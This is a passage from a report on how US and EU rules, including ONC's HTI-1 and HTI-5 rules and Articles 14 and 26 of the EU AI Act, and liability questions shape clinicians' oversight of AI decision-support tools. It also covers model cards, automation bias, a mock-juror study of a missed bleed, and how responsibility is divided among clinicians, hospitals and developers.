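Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. ONC's 2024 HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software to make information about decision support available by the end of that year.

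According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had to describe a tool's output, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and training and test data, and state whether it used certain demographic, social and health data. Users had to be able to see a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these descriptions, often called model cards, to nutrition labels.

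On 28 October 2026, ONC published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5 that removes these requirements. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that, from 28 December 2026, developers will no longer have to provide any of this information for certification or follow the risk-management requirements for predictive tools.

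ONC's general aim was to reduce the burden on developers. When it proposed removing the model cards, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The evidence in earlier sections, including the Duke team's account of its Model Facts sheet, does not contradict this, though a lack of evidence that disclosure works does not show that it fails.

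Model cards could also help people who never see patients, such as hospital managers like those who traced the failures of five AI tools to their labels. If a committee finds a badly chosen label before buying a system, doctors don't have to catch the resulting errors one patient at a time. Judging model cards only by whether doctors open them would miss this benefit.

Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts. Legal 500 advises them to review their software agreements, since many features that certification used to guarantee will depend on negotiation. A hospital could require a developer to disclose the label, the list of codes and the reason for the default threshold, which would be more useful than much of what HTI-1 required. A small hospital may have too little bargaining power to get this. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health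 IT Certification* notes that developers of predictive tools may still have duties under FDA rules and nondiscrimination laws.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it.

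Article 14 also names automation bias. Developers must provide the system in a way that enables users to remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much. Awareness alone may not be enough, since planted errors still misled the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's first trial.

Article 26 makes oversight partly the duty of organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals. They must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A hospital that asked a junior doctor to review hundreds of alerts a day without training would struggle to argue that it had complied. But Article 26 does not specify how much time or training is enough.

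The Act requires developers to supply instructions covering a system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, relevant information about its inputs and training data. They must record more in the technical documentation they prepare for regulators and the bodies that assess systems before sale, including important design choices and how they labelled the data. A developer may therefore have to explain how it labelled the data in more detail to an assessor than to the doctor who uses the system.

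#### Which date applies to medical devices

The AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Those laws include medical device legislation, according to the law firm Freshfields, so the later date applies to decision support that is a medical device and needs an independent assessment before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment in the EU. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so triage software that is not a medical device could fall under the earlier date.

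A developer that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system into use before the relevant date can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a sepsis alert in 2029 that its developer never designed to meet Article 14.

The requirements themselves may also change. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit some of them, including Article 14, where the product laws in Annex I already give equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way.

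Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a separate proposal to make medical device law the main framework for AI in devices. The Omnibus has already moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. If lawmakers did the same for medical devices, Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply to them directly, and clinicians would depend on whatever oversight requirements lawmakers added to device law.

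Organisations that develop or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the Omnibus weakened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The new text makes clear that they do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

### Whether the rules give clinicians a part in choosing criteria

None of these rules gives clinicians a right to help choose a system's label, codes, inputs, comparison variables or threshold. FDA's guidance allows them to do so, however. It mentions order sets tailored to a clinician's preferences, and software that flags abnormal test results using ranges that a laboratory or health professional set in advance. In the second case a clinician could set the alert threshold, but FDA does not require developers to offer this option.

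The AI Act encourages developers to adopt voluntary codes of conduct, which can promote the participation of affected groups in design. Under its binding rules, the clinician's role is mainly to oversee a finished system.

The Act could discourage hospitals from changing a system's criteria, because an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the developer's legal duties. Suppose clinicians at a hospital discover that a sepsis model predicts billing codes, and the hospital retrains it on diagnoses from chart review. The hospital might then have to show that the revised model meets the Act's requirements. Under the Omnibus, the original developer would have to supply technical documentation and describe known limitations, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Adjusting a threshold within limits that the developer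 had planned for would probably not make the hospital responsible for the developer's duties.

### How mock jurors judged a missed bleed

Regulators decide what a clinician should be able to review, and a court may later decide whether she reviewed it carefully enough. In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had breached her duty of care if she had read the scan once, compared with 53% if she had read it twice.

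This difference of about 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 points, if equal numbers of participants judged each version. The effect was therefore probably real, although its size is uncertain. A second reading may have persuaded some participants that the radiologist had been careful, even though she missed the same bleed, but more than half still blamed her.

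A hospital could respond by having radiologists read each scan before and after seeing the AI's result. That might protect the radiologists in court, but it would not necessarily prevent errors. In the trial that compared the two orders, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output scored no better overall than those who saw it first.

The experiment measured how people judge a radiologist, not how radiologists behave. Its percentages do not estimate a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit, because in a real negligence case the patient would usually also have to show that the missed bleed caused harm, and both sides could call expert witnesses.

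#### Fear of blame and agreement with AI

Even so, a radiologist who heard about this result might become reluctant to disagree with AI. Suppose it flags a bleed on 100 scans where she sees none, and five of the patients have one. If she rejects every flag, she is right 95 times, but there is a record that the software flagged the five bleeds she missed. She could avoid missing any by accepting every flag. The other 95 patients would then have unnecessary tests or treatment, but they are much less likely to sue her than patients whose bleeds she missed.

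Accepting the flags could still be right for patients if another scan is safe and a missed bleed could be fatal. But the radiologist may accept them to protect herself even when further tests or treatment would do more harm than good. This would look the same as automation bias in hospital records. But she might know that the AI was probably wrong, in which case training her to recognise its errors would not change her decision.

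Fear of blame could also encourage omission errors. When the AI marks nothing, a radiologist with a slight doubt has less reason to fear agreeing with it, because the record will contain no warning if she is wrong. The mock-juror experiment does not show how strong this effect would be, or whether jurors would also blame a doctor for following a false alarm. A doctor who expected that blame might reject more of the AI's advice, including correct advice.

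### The dispute over final responsibility

There are good reasons to leave the final decision, and responsibility for it, with the clinician. She can examine the patient, ask questions and find information the software does not have. The patient also has an identifiable person to ask for an explanation. If a hospital could blame the software for any decision that followed its advice, clinicians might have less reason to check that advice.

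The pilots and the Duke nurses described earlier provide some evidence that accountability encourages checking. But assigning responsibility does not reliably improve decisions. In Liu and Wu's trial, telling physicians they were fully responsible had almost no effect on their accuracy.

The main objection is that a clinician cannot meaningfully oversee a system without enough time and information. AHRQ points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' mental workload, and that clinicians may have to review its outputs less carefully to get that benefit. A hospital may therefore be unable to save clinicians' time and also have them fully review every output.

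Staff at one health system spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 alerts. Reviewing each alert for two minutes would have taken them about 1,770 hours. Many of the alerts did not need two minutes, but the health system could not reasonably have claimed that its staff carefully reviewed them all.

Extra time does not help a clinician who was never given the information she needs. If a sepsis model trained on billing codes misses a patient with pneumonia and failing kidneys, the doctor is still responsible for examining the patient and noticing that she is seriously ill. But it would be unfair to also hold the doctor responsible for not knowing that the model often misses such patients. She had no way to know, whereas the model's developers could have found out and the hospital could have asked.

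Responsibility could depend on what each party was able to know and change. The doctor would answer for what she could check at the bedside, the hospital for training and workload, and the developer for the criteria and for disclosing their weaknesses. Article 26 partly does this by giving hospitals their own duties. Dividing responsibility would be difficult in practice because several failures can contribute to the same injury. A patient should not have to work out which party caused which part before receiving compensation.

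Such a division would also affect clinicians who help design a system. A surgeon who had chosen the billing codes as a label would know their weaknesses, and a patient's lawyer could ask why she had trusted the alert anyway. Her hospital could reduce this risk by recording the committee's decisions as its own and telling all users about the weaknesses. Otherwise, clinicians might decide it was safer not to take part.
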